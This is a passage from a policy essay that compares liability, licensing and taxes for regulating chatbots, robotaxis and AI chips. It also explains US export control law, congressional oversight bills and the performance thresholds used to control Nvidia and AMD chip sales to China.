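A chatbot company knows far more than any agency about what its product tells children, which by itself favors liability. But Shavell argues that the case for liability also depends on what victims know, and parents often haven't seen the conversations. Harm is also hard to prove. *Mapping AI Policy*, a March 2026 primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the platforms often control the data needed to measure psychological harm. Families have sued after suicides, but they are much less likely to sue when a child sleeps badly or stops seeing friends.

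Market pressure doesn't fill the gap. Customers who know a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives its maker a reason to improve it, but a thirteen-year-old can't judge a chatbot's risks. Large developers could pay a verdict over a single death, but the maker of a small companion app might not be able to. Chatbots therefore seem to belong in the middle of Shavell's range, where combining duties with lawsuits works best. California has moved this way by adding audits and age checks to a law that relied mainly on private suits.

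A robotaxi crash is easier to litigate because it happens at a known place and time, the victim usually knows which vehicle was involved, and the car's sensors have recorded it. An operator with a parent as rich as Waymo's can also pay damages. Liability therefore gives a strong incentive to prevent collisions, but it does little about near misses.

Liability may also fail to limit how much a company drives. Under negligence, the usual rule, a company pays for an accident only if it took less care than a court considers due. Shavell shows that a company that meets this standard has no reason to count the remaining accidents as a cost, so it will do too much of a risky activity. Strict liability solves this problem by making the company pay however careful it was. A permit that limits where a company may drive, as Waymo's does, also helps.

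Suppose a foreign military laboratory obtains 10,000 advanced AI chips through a reseller. The laboratory knows what it plans to do with them and has good reason to hide it. The chipmaker knows the hardware but may not know the final user, and US intelligence agencies may know more about that user. A lawsuit would have little chance of success, because foreign governments are largely immune in American courts and a judgment would be hard to collect abroad. The harm could also exceed any defendant's assets. This case fits the last row of the table, where regulation alone is the better choice in Shavell's model.

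Administrative cost is the only factor that clearly counts against licensing. Courts deal with cases in which harm has occurred, whereas a licensing office has to examine harmless sales too. Shavell (2012) found that this gives negligence law a built-in cost advantage, and that courts can examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. But by several estimates that Shavell cites, litigation costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Licensing is also more practical for chips than for conversations, because a few companies sell most chips, often in very large orders.

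Lawmakers could instead make the chipmaker liable for what its customers do. Shavell lists this approach, vicarious liability, among the remedies for injurers who cannot pay, and Nvidia has the money and some ability to investigate its buyers. But a court would have to connect a particular harm with particular chips, and the evidence would be inside a foreign military program. Export law avoids this problem by penalizing a seller for shipping without a required license, even if no one can show that harm followed.

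### What the accident model leaves out

The injurer in Shavell's model doesn't want an accident and would prevent it if prevention were cheap. A military that uses chips to design better missiles wants the result the United States fears. Asking it to take more care wouldn't help, so the only useful question is whether it should have the chips at all.

AI chips also have many uses. The same server can run simulations for a drug company or a weapons laboratory, and the seller may not know which it will be. An inspector can check a car for defective brakes before it leaves the factory, but the danger from a chip depends on what the buyer, or someone who buys it later, chooses to do with it. Licensing officials therefore have to judge the customer and the destination as well as the product.

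Finally, the harm may have no individual victim. If another country's codebreaking or missile guidance improves, the military balance shifts, but nobody has an injury to sue over. If a war follows, court-awarded damages would come too late. Such harm calls for action in advance. But while a jury can examine the evidence that a chatbot contributed to a death, outsiders can rarely test an official's judgment that a shipment would have strengthened an army, particularly if the evidence is classified. Unnecessary controls can therefore survive for years.

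### Why governments can control compute

A strong case for acting early would be of little use if governments had nothing to control. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that four properties make compute unusually suitable for government control.

Large concentrations of AI chips are detectable because training an advanced model takes thousands of them in a large data center, with heavy demands for power and cooling. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. Some are visible in satellite images. But an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are computing.

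Compute is excludable, meaning its owner can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and nobody else can use it while one user occupies its full capacity. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who downloads them can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, so they can set a legal threshold based on a metric such as total processing performance. Research talent is essential to AI too, but no one has a good unit for it, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control people.

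The last property is a concentrated supply chain. Nvidia and TSMC have large market shares, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading foundries use to print the finest circuits. A government that can influence a few companies can therefore affect most of the world's supply of AI chips.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. They rate a finished model as equally concentrated but "low" on detectability and quantifiability. They argue that officials can't reliably find every use of AI, which makes it harder to regulate the way most industries are, through rules on how people use products. Running a single copy of a model takes relatively little compute, and thieves can steal a model and run it elsewhere. Some harms also spread far beyond the original user.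 If a model helped someone design a new pathogen, for example, the design could circulate. Governments already control nuclear materials and the ingredients of chemical weapons for comparable reasons. Sastry and colleagues would limit compute controls to large-scale computing and to risks that justify action in advance, rather than use them as a general method for AI.

A conversation has almost none of the four properties. It is private, it uses very little compute, and a child who loses access to one chatbot can often download another. California's daily limit for children requires companies to count minutes, but two hours of algebra help and two hours of encouragement to self-harm count the same.

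Driverless cars fall between chips and chatbots. They are easy to see and count, a state can keep them off its roads, and one company operates most of those in California. These features help explain why permits work for robotaxis. But the danger comes from the individual decisions a car makes, which no measurement of its processor could predict.

### Why refuse a sale instead of taxing it?

The weakness of lawsuits doesn't by itself justify refusing sales, because a government could instead tax each chip by the amount of harm it expects and collect the tax from a seller within its reach. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, found that such a tax can make up for the incentive lost when injurers escape suit. For chips, the tax would need a different rate for each buyer, since a hospital and an army pose different risks, and an army would try to pass as a hospital to get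 a lower rate.

A deeper objection comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*, which asks whether a planner should set a price and let people choose the amount, or set the amount directly. If the planner has full knowledge, the choice makes no difference, because every quantity has a price that produces it. But when the planner is unsure of costs, setting a price leaves the quantity uncertain. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply planes would be wasteful, since some could do it much more cheaply than others. But if the government offered a price per flight instead, too few planes might come, and people would die.

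Chips can pose a similar problem. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that officials charge $10,000 per chip and expect a foreign laboratory to buy 5,000. They believe the danger rises sharply once the laboratory has 20,000, enough for a project it could not otherwise attempt. If the laboratory values the chips more than officials guessed, it may buy 30,000. The government would then collect $300 million but fail to protect security as it intended. A cap of 5,000 would have prevented this, though it would also have blocked some harmless sales. A presumption of denial sets the cap close to zero.

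Weitzman's formula for the advantage of prices over quantities is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2(C″)²

The formula applies here if chips withheld from a risky buyer are treated as the good that the government wants. B″ then describes how quickly the benefit of withholding one more chip falls, so it is negative. C″ describes how quickly the cost of withholding one more rises, so it is positive, and σ² measures the uncertainty about that cost. Prices are the better instrument when Δ is positive, and quantities are better when the benefit of one more withheld chip falls faster than its cost rises, as happens near a threshold. Weitzman's own examples of such rapidly falling benefits include the level of defense that just neutralizes an opponent's offense.

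Under the formula, a tax would do better than denying chips if every additional chip adds about the same small amount of danger, because the benefit curve for withholding chips would be nearly straight. No one has published a reliable curve for military risk, so the case for denial rests on a judgment that thresholds exist. That case may weaken over time. Weitzman expected the benefit curve to become straighter in the long run as people find substitutes. Once a country can make its own chips or rent them abroad, withholding one more American chip matters less.

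Prices gain an advantage when many independent producers supply a good, because a price leads those with the lowest costs to supply most of it. A few companies supply most AI chips, so that advantage is probably small. Several governments also control parts of the supply chain, and each may respond to the others. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) models pollution control across jurisdictions and finds that each government should still follow the original rule for choosing between prices and quantities, provided that their uncertainties are independent. The United States has combined the two approaches by requiring licenses and adding a 25 percent charge on certain chip sales.

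### Trading the tools

The tools used to regulate driverless cars would do little to control chips. If a reseller in Southeast Asia diverted a server full of Nvidia chips to a military laboratory in China, a recall would accomplish nothing, because the chips would have no defect and the laboratory wouldn't send them back. Waymo can correct a fault by changing the software in its own fleet, but a chipmaker doesn't normally control a processor after selling it. Researchers have proposed building controls into chips, which would narrow this difference if they worked.

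A damages suit would need a plaintiff with a measurable loss and a defendant who would obey the court. Prosecutors might reach the reseller or an American accomplice, and fear of punishment could deter others, but the laboratory would keep its chips.

Among chatbot rules, age checks are the closest equivalent to the know-your-customer checks used for chip exports. Both are used to determine whether a customer is eligible before a sale or service goes ahead, and false information, such as a wrong birth date or a shell company, can defeat them. A chatbot company that discovers the deception can close the account, but an exporter may already have shipped the server. A mistaken approval is therefore much more serious for chips, unless the customer only rents them.

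An export license wouldn't protect a child from a harmful chatbot. When an American teenager talks to a chatbot that runs in an American data center, nothing crosses a border. If the chips were abroad, a licensing official would ask who owned the data center and how powerful its hardware was, but neither answer would show whether the chatbot discourages a suicidal user from telling a parent. Cutting the supply of chips wouldn't help much either, because running a copy of a harmful chatbot takes so little compute. An export license also wouldn't keep driverless cars out of freeway work zones.

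The test rules out *export* licenses for chatbots, but a government could still require approval before a chatbot's release, as Britain will for self-driving vehicles. The case for chip controls doesn't settle whether it should, because that depends on the risks of chatbots.

### Seven design factors

*Mapping AI Policy* condenses many of these considerations into seven factors for lawmakers. The first is whether to prevent harm or respond to it. Prevention makes more sense when harm is fast or irreversible, but it requires lawmakers to predict the harm and can easily restrict too much. Waiting lets society learn, but people are harmed in the process. Liability responds to harm, though the prospect of paying damages can also prevent it.

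The next factor is whether a policy weakens attackers or strengthens defenses. Export controls weaken attackers, while better cybersecurity helps protect against attackers regardless of who they are or what chips they have. The primer recommends strengthening defenses where possible, because restrictions encourage workarounds and can reduce the benefits of AI. But it accepts that there is no good defense against some dangers, such as nuclear weapons. A supporter of chip controls would have to argue that this is at least partly true of military AI.

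Lawmakers should also consider how a rule affects the concentration of power. A chip market with few suppliers is easier to control, but it is also more fragile, and large companies can use their influence to weaken the rules that apply to them.

The fourth factor is how early to act in the chain from chip to user. Rules that apply earlier in the chain are less precise. A chip control can obstruct medical research and climate modeling as much as weapons work, while a rule for companion chatbots need not affect a homework tool. That precision requires someone to monitor how people use the product.

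The fifth is enforcement, which depends on whether an agency can observe violations, has the money and expertise to pursue them, and can impose meaningful penalties. The primer stresses that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, so better detection may achieve more than larger fines. Ordinary enforcement works against a company with an office in California, but controls on chips and cloud computing become more valuable when the targets are foreign adversaries and anonymous users, because officials can restrict the supply without reaching the user.

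The sixth factor comes from tort law and assigns responsibility to the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For a chatbot's failures, that is often the developer or the company offering the service. For diverted chips, it is less obvious. The primer would often assign responsibility to people who deliberately misuse AI, but a foreign military won't cooperate, so the duty falls on a seller who may know much less.

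The last factor is whether to regulate at all. Technical standards, government purchasing and investment in defenses are alternatives. According to the primer, a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none, because it burdens the companies that comply and creates an illusion of oversight.

The primer also identifies three weaknesses of chip controls: they are blunt, they give buyers a reason to develop alternatives, and they depend on compute being a good proxy for what an AI system can do. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with fewer or older chips, controls on the most powerful chips will miss those systems. The argument for licensing chips is therefore strongest while dangerous uses need a great deal of advanced hardware and few countries can make it.

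## Who makes the chip rules, and under what law?

Licensing gives officials a lot of discretion, so it matters who they are and who can overrule them. The main law for chips is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in August 2018 as part of that year's defense bill. ECRA gave a permanent basis to rules that presidents had kept going for years under emergency powers after an older export statute lapsed.

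### What the act allows

The act, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), permits controls only after full consideration of their economic impact. They may go only as far as necessary to restrict goods that would harm US national security by adding significantly to another country's military potential, or to serve US foreign policy or meet international obligations. The act also lists more specific purposes, such as preserving American military superiority and protecting human rights.

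Some of these purposes conflict. The act also states that national security requires American companies to be competitive in world markets, and that one country's controls generally work less well when buyers can easily get the same goods elsewhere. A senator who wants stricter chip controls and an Nvidia lobbyist can therefore both cite the act. Officials must further all of its objectives, but they decide how to weigh them.

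The act gives its powers to the president and the secretary of commerce, and BIS exercises most of them. BIS can list goods and foreign parties, require licenses, attach conditions, and suspend or revoke a license. It can also notify a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a license. Nvidia learned of the first limits on its A100 and H100 chips from such a letter in August 2022, more than a month before BIS published its rules. BIS agents can inspect records, seize goods, check on shipments after they arrive, and make arrests.

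A company that breaks the rules without meaning to can still face a civil fine for each violation. The maximum is $300,000, which the government adjusts for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A company that illegally sold $50 million in servers could be fined $100 million. BIS can also ban the company from exporting controlled goods, which might hurt a chipmaker more than the fine. Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Anyone convicted must also forfeit the proceeds.

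### Which agencies decide

BIS shares licensing decisions with other departments. A 1995 executive order, whose procedures Congress endorsed in ECRA, lets the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications and generally gives them 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Disagreements go to the Operating Committee for Export Policy, whose chair, a Commerce Department official, normally decides. A department that loses there can appeal to more senior officials, then to the cabinet level and finally to the president.

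Interagency review is better at catching a bad license than at restraining a president's policy. If Commerce wants to let a Chinese cloud company buy H200s, for example, Defense can object and appeal to more senior officials, and it may know things about the buyer that Commerce doesn't. But the appeal will probably fail if the president favors the sale.

According to The Vanguard USA (2026), BIS said that two other bodies had ordered and written the November 2026 rule on chips in overseas data centers: the National Security Council, which is the president's staff for security policy, and the Treasury Department. This was unusual because BIS normally presents its rules as its own work. ECRA tells the president to rely on the secretaries of commerce, defense, state and energy, the director of national intelligence, and other agency heads "as appropriate". The Treasury can take part under that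 last phrase.

The statement came while lawmakers were criticizing Commerce's handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of helping China get restricted chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The timing leaves Congress unsure which officials should answer for the rule, though it doesn't prove that the White House had lost confidence in the department.

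### Changing a rule overnight

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on H200 sales to China in January 2026, it published a final rule that took effect the same day. Most federal agencies can't do this, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and then wait before the final rule takes effect. BIS relied on an exemption in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Because it didn't have to invite comments, it also didn't have to analyze the rule's effects on small businesses.

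Section 4821 of the U.S. Code also exempts export control functions from the APA's provisions on judicial review, which people use to ask a judge to strike down an arbitrary rule. The main exception is for civil penalties, which BIS can impose only after offering a formal hearing. A security group that thought the January rule reckless, or a chipmaker that thought an earlier rule too strict, could not have used the APA to ask a court whether BIS had weighed the evidence properly. Judges may still hear constitutional claims, and perhaps a claim that BIS clearly exceeded its powers, but those are much harder to win.

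Before amending the export regulations, the president must notify one committee in each chamber of Congress and explain the reason for the change, but the committees cannot stop it.

In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, called an earlier version of the exemption unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it. The Conference accepted that exports are a sensitive area and wanted court review to burden foreign policy as little as possible. Congress still included the exemption in the 2018 act. BIS can ask for comments anyway, and often does so after issuing a rule. The act requires a comment period when agencies identify "emerging and foundational" technologies to control, so Congress evidently considered public comment compatible with national security in at least some cases.

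### How courts test car and chatbot rules

NHTSA has a harder time issuing rules. Under the 1966 vehicle safety law, a standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. The agency has to propose the standard, take comments and justify it with evidence, and opponents can then challenge it in a federal appeals court.

The same rules apply when NHTSA weakens a standard. In 1981 it dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurance companies sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The January 2026 chip rule also relaxed a protection, but nobody could bring an equivalent suit. But strict procedure also makes NHTSA slow to write new standards, which is probably one reason that none yet covers driving software.

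State legislatures write chatbot laws, and they don't need to compile evidence as an agency does. The main legal risk to these laws is the First Amendment. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not shown that the games caused harm.

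New York's rule against chatbots flattering minors could be vulnerable for the same reason, because it applies based on what the chatbot says. A duty to disclose that a chatbot isn't human is easier to defend. Much depends on whether other courts follow the judge in Megan Garcia's case, who declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

Export controls on hardware largely avoid First Amendment problems because a processor isn't speech, but controls on software may face them. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruling on a challenge to export rules held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code.

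### What states can regulate

California could not have responded to the January rule by banning H200 shipments to China from its ports. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and the Supreme Court has been strict with states that conduct their own foreign policy. In 2000 it struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business in Burma, because the law undercut the president's discretion under federal sanctions. Exporters could also easily avoid a state ban by shipping from somewhere else.

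Chatbots are different because states can regulate them under their general authority to protect residents' health and safety, and because families' lawsuits mostly rely on state law. No federal statute specifically on children's chatbots has displaced that authority or the state law behind those lawsuits. Authority over cars is divided between the federal government and the states. When NHTSA has a standard for one aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state can't enforce a different standard for that aspect. But California can still keep Waymo off its freeways, because that restriction doesn't set a performance standard.

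### Could Congress override state AI laws?

Congress could take over much of this area through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. As of early December 2026, it had not passed a general preemption of state AI laws. The table draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

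| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Would have blocked state AI laws | The Senate removed it from a budget bill, 99–1 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | A Justice Department task force challenges state laws in court; states with "onerous" laws lose some federal broadband money | In force, but an order cannot repeal a state law |
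| Federal Trade Commission policy statement, July 2026 | Would treat state laws as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation | Proposed |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Would freeze state laws on how developers build models for three years | Its authors split it into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would bar new state duties on developers of the largest models in three areas: risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | One of its two authors is rewriting it |

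That author is Democratic representative Lori Trahan. Her outline of November 19 would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, an approach called floor preemption. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Even the original bill would keep state protections for minors, so California's Adam's Law would probably survive either version.

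The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. More concretely, the group's president, Matt Schruers, argues that some online safety laws require companies to verify ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Floor preemption might not solve that problem, because both requirements could count as more protective than federal law.

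Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to keep authority over children's safety and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks. He told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", too long to stop states from responding. The White House had helped defeat his AI bill in February by calling it "unfixable" in a letter to Utah's Senate majority leader.

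The preemption attempts in the table concern the duties states impose on AI companies, not chip controls, and states have no chip export rules to displace. Negotiations over the annual defense bill have covered both subjects, however. In December 2025 the final bill left out both preemption and the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025).

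### The AI Overwatch Act

The Commerce Department can allow or block chip exports without asking Congress. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill in December 2025 to change that. His committee approved it 42 to 2 the following month.

The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), as introduced, would require BIS to notify two committees at least 30 days before licensing an advanced AI chip for China or five other countries. BIS would have to name the buyer and the number of chips requested. It would also have to certify that the sale would not help the destination country's military or reduce the supply for American customers, and include its supporting analysis. Congress could block the license by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. ECRA already requires 30 days' notice for some exports to countries that support terrorism,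 but it gives Congress no special procedure to block them.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that Congress has used the same process for arms sales since 1976. The main weakness of this process is that a joint resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In 2019, Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. Under Mast's bill, even an override would have to come within the 30 days. More immediately, the bill would cancel existing licenses for the listed countries and stop new ones until the administration had sent Congress a strategy on chip exports.

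The bill would let Congress block a sale that BIS wanted to approve, but not approve one that BIS had refused. Some opponents objected that it took control away from the president. The activist Laura Loomer warned that a Democratic House could "greenlight" sales to China, as Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reported. The bill would not give the House that power.

Buyers who know that a restriction is coming can stockpile chips, which supports letting BIS tighten rules quickly and without notice. This is a much weaker argument against Mast's bill, which would delay approvals but still let BIS refuse a license immediately.

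Secrecy is a more serious concern. License files can contain business secrets and intelligence about buyers, so ECRA generally keeps them from the public. But it lets the leaders of the relevant committees see them, and a full committee can release confidential information if it decides that withholding it would harm the national interest. On November 19, 2026, Mast released records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, though none had shipped by then, according to Lau and colleagues. Opponents could reasonably worry that wider access would lead to more disclosures. Yet without the release, voters would have known little about how many chips had been approved. Confidential committee review would address most of the concern about secrecy.

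A former congressman makes a different objection in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted for a defense bill that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Congress did not let the president relax those rules until the defense bill for 2013, so a mistake in a statute can last a long time. This example is a stronger argument against a ban written into law than against a review of individual licenses.

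The bill may now become more like a ban. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act on tracking chips and a third bill on chipmaking equipment. As of mid-November, the White House had contributed provisions on overseas data centers but had not endorsed the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

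Accounts of the revised version differ. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, and negotiators had not released its final text, so it was unclear whether the 30-day review was still in it. If only a Blackwell-level ban remains, the administration will still decide on H200 sales without Congress.

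## Which chips need a license, and what can be sold to China?

Whether a chip needs an export license depends first on how fast it does arithmetic. BIS measures this with total processing performance (TPP), which anyone can work out from a chip's data sheet:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations on data sheets, a multiplication and an addition. An exporter can therefore take the speed on the data sheet and multiply it by the bit length of the numbers. Most AI chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the result is usually the same for both. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion 16-bit ones, has a TPP of 4,800 either way. If the results differ, the chip's TPP is the highest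 one.

A chip's data sheet can overstate the speed that counts under the regulations. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H200, but that figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some numbers that are zero. The regulations exclude sparsity, which halves the speed to 1,979 trillion and gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832.

BIS also uses a second measure:

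Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area is the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic silicon that is made with modern three-dimensional transistors. The H200's is about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4.

### The thresholds

Entry 3A090 of the control list combines the two measures. The thresholds below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

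| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

A chip belongs in the entry if it fits any row. Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centers are exempt unless their TPP reaches 4,800, so most gaming cards don't need a license. Entry 4A090, for computers, covers a server if it contains a chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds, and sets no separate speed limit.

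Since November 19, 2026, these chips have needed a license for most destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a license if the exporter reports the sale.

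For China, the next table applies the formula to four chips, using speeds and memory bandwidths from the manufacturers' data sheets. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can exchange with its memory each second.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment of a sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the 3A090 thresholds, but BIS has required a license since April 2025 |
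| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review if the seller meets the conditions |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review if the seller meets the conditions |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | About 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

### Chips designed to fit the limits

Chipmakers can design chips to stay below a control threshold. The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it reached the equivalent of 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same arithmetic speed but a connection of only 400 gigabytes a second, and could sell it without a license. It did the same with the newer H100, cutting the connection from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 to make the H800.

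The bandwidth condition made sense because training a large model depends on fast connections between chips. But Chinese buyers of the H800 still got a chip that could do arithmetic as fast as the H100. Slower connections only delay training, and engineers can reduce the delay by dividing the model so that the chips exchange less data.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the bandwidth condition. A total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was now enough to require a license, so the A800 and H800 now needed one. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the new text also simplified the calculations, after a commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule.

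Performance density, which BIS introduced at the same time, makes it harder to evade the TPP limit by selling smaller chips. If a designer divided an H200 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but would still need a license because its density would be 19.4. If the designer divided it into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583 and would not need a license, but a buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips and would lose time and power in doing so.

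Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about as much silicon as the H100 but only 15 percent of its 8-bit arithmetic speed. The lower speed reduces both its TPP and its density. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold in one row, and its density of about 2.9 is just under the 3.2 threshold in another.

The new thresholds did not cover memory, and the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the original H100. Bandwidth matters most for inference, which means running a finished model, because the chip has to read much of the model from memory to produce each word of an answer. This often takes longer than the calculations. The H20 was therefore good for inference, though poor for training. It also ran CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that Chinese developers already used, and it sold very well in China.

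In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license for the H20, and Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge as a result. In July the administration said it would allow sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, objected that the H20, particularly its memory, was far better than anything Chinese companies could make in quantity. He also pointed to reports that the Chinese internet company Tencent had used H20s to train a large model, possibly in a cluster powerful enough to count as a supercomputer under US rules. The supercomputer end-use control can require a license even for chips below the thresholds.

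Moolenaar wanted a moving limit set just above the best chip China can produce at scale, not another ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. American companies could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers much that they couldn't buy at home. The proposal targets what matters for security better than a fixed limit does. But officials would have to estimate the output and quality of Chinese factories, which is much harder than reading a data sheet, and chipmakers would have to plan products years ahead without knowing the limit.

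### The January 2026 rule, condition by condition

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on January 15, 2026. It changed only how it reviews license applications, and only for sellers who meet a list of conditions. Every sale of the H200 to China still needs a license, because the 3A090 thresholds stayed the same and the chip's TPP is more than three times the limit.

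The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is under the TPP limit by less than half a percent, while Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China because earlier rules didn't limit memory bandwidth. The bandwidth limit closes that kind of gap, but it is well above the H20's bandwidth.

Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of its shipments to customers in the United States, measured in total TPP. If Nvidia had sold American customers a million H200s, it could send half a million to China. The count starts with the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States, so several years of American sales can allow a large volume of exports in one year. Each product has its own cap, so AMD's sales to China don't reduce the amount Nvidia can sell there.

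A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its allowance under the cap is zero. The rule also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Exporters therefore can't use this route for a new chip like the A800 or the H20. In July 2026 the government was still reviewing one such chip, Nvidia's B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chips, according to Forkast.

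The seller must also certify that there is enough supply in the United States. Exports may not delay any existing or new order from an American customer for any of the seller's advanced chips, not just the model going to China. Production for China also may not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. These conditions are hard to meet when buyers are waiting for chips. Nvidia makes the H200 on a version of the TSMC process that it also uses for Blackwell, so a critic could argue that any new H200 for China displaces a better chip for an American company. Nvidia could answer that packaging or memory, not the foundry, limits its output. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but it would need the company's production plans to settle that dispute.

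Before export, an independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The lab must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in the sale. It confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed and memory capacity. Testing protects against a seller who understates what a chip can do, but it doesn't show how the buyer will use the chip.

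The seller must confirm that the chips are not for a military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no military user or company on the Entity List will get remote access to them. It must also describe the buyer's know-your-customer checks and physical security. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must list the intended remote users from China and seven other places. The buyer may not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to users the application didn't disclose, unless BIS agrees.

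The customer conditions are the part of the rule that matters most for limiting military use, but they are also the hardest for the United States to verify. Most of the information about them comes from the Chinese buyer, and an American exporter has few ways to check it. A performance test can reveal a false data sheet, but it can't show whether a data center near Beijing later gives an army researcher a login.

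### What still faces a presumption of denial

The January rule is narrower than "H200s for China" suggests. BIS still presumes that it will refuse:

- chips at or above either performance limit, including Blackwell chips such as the B200;
- H200s for Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed countries;
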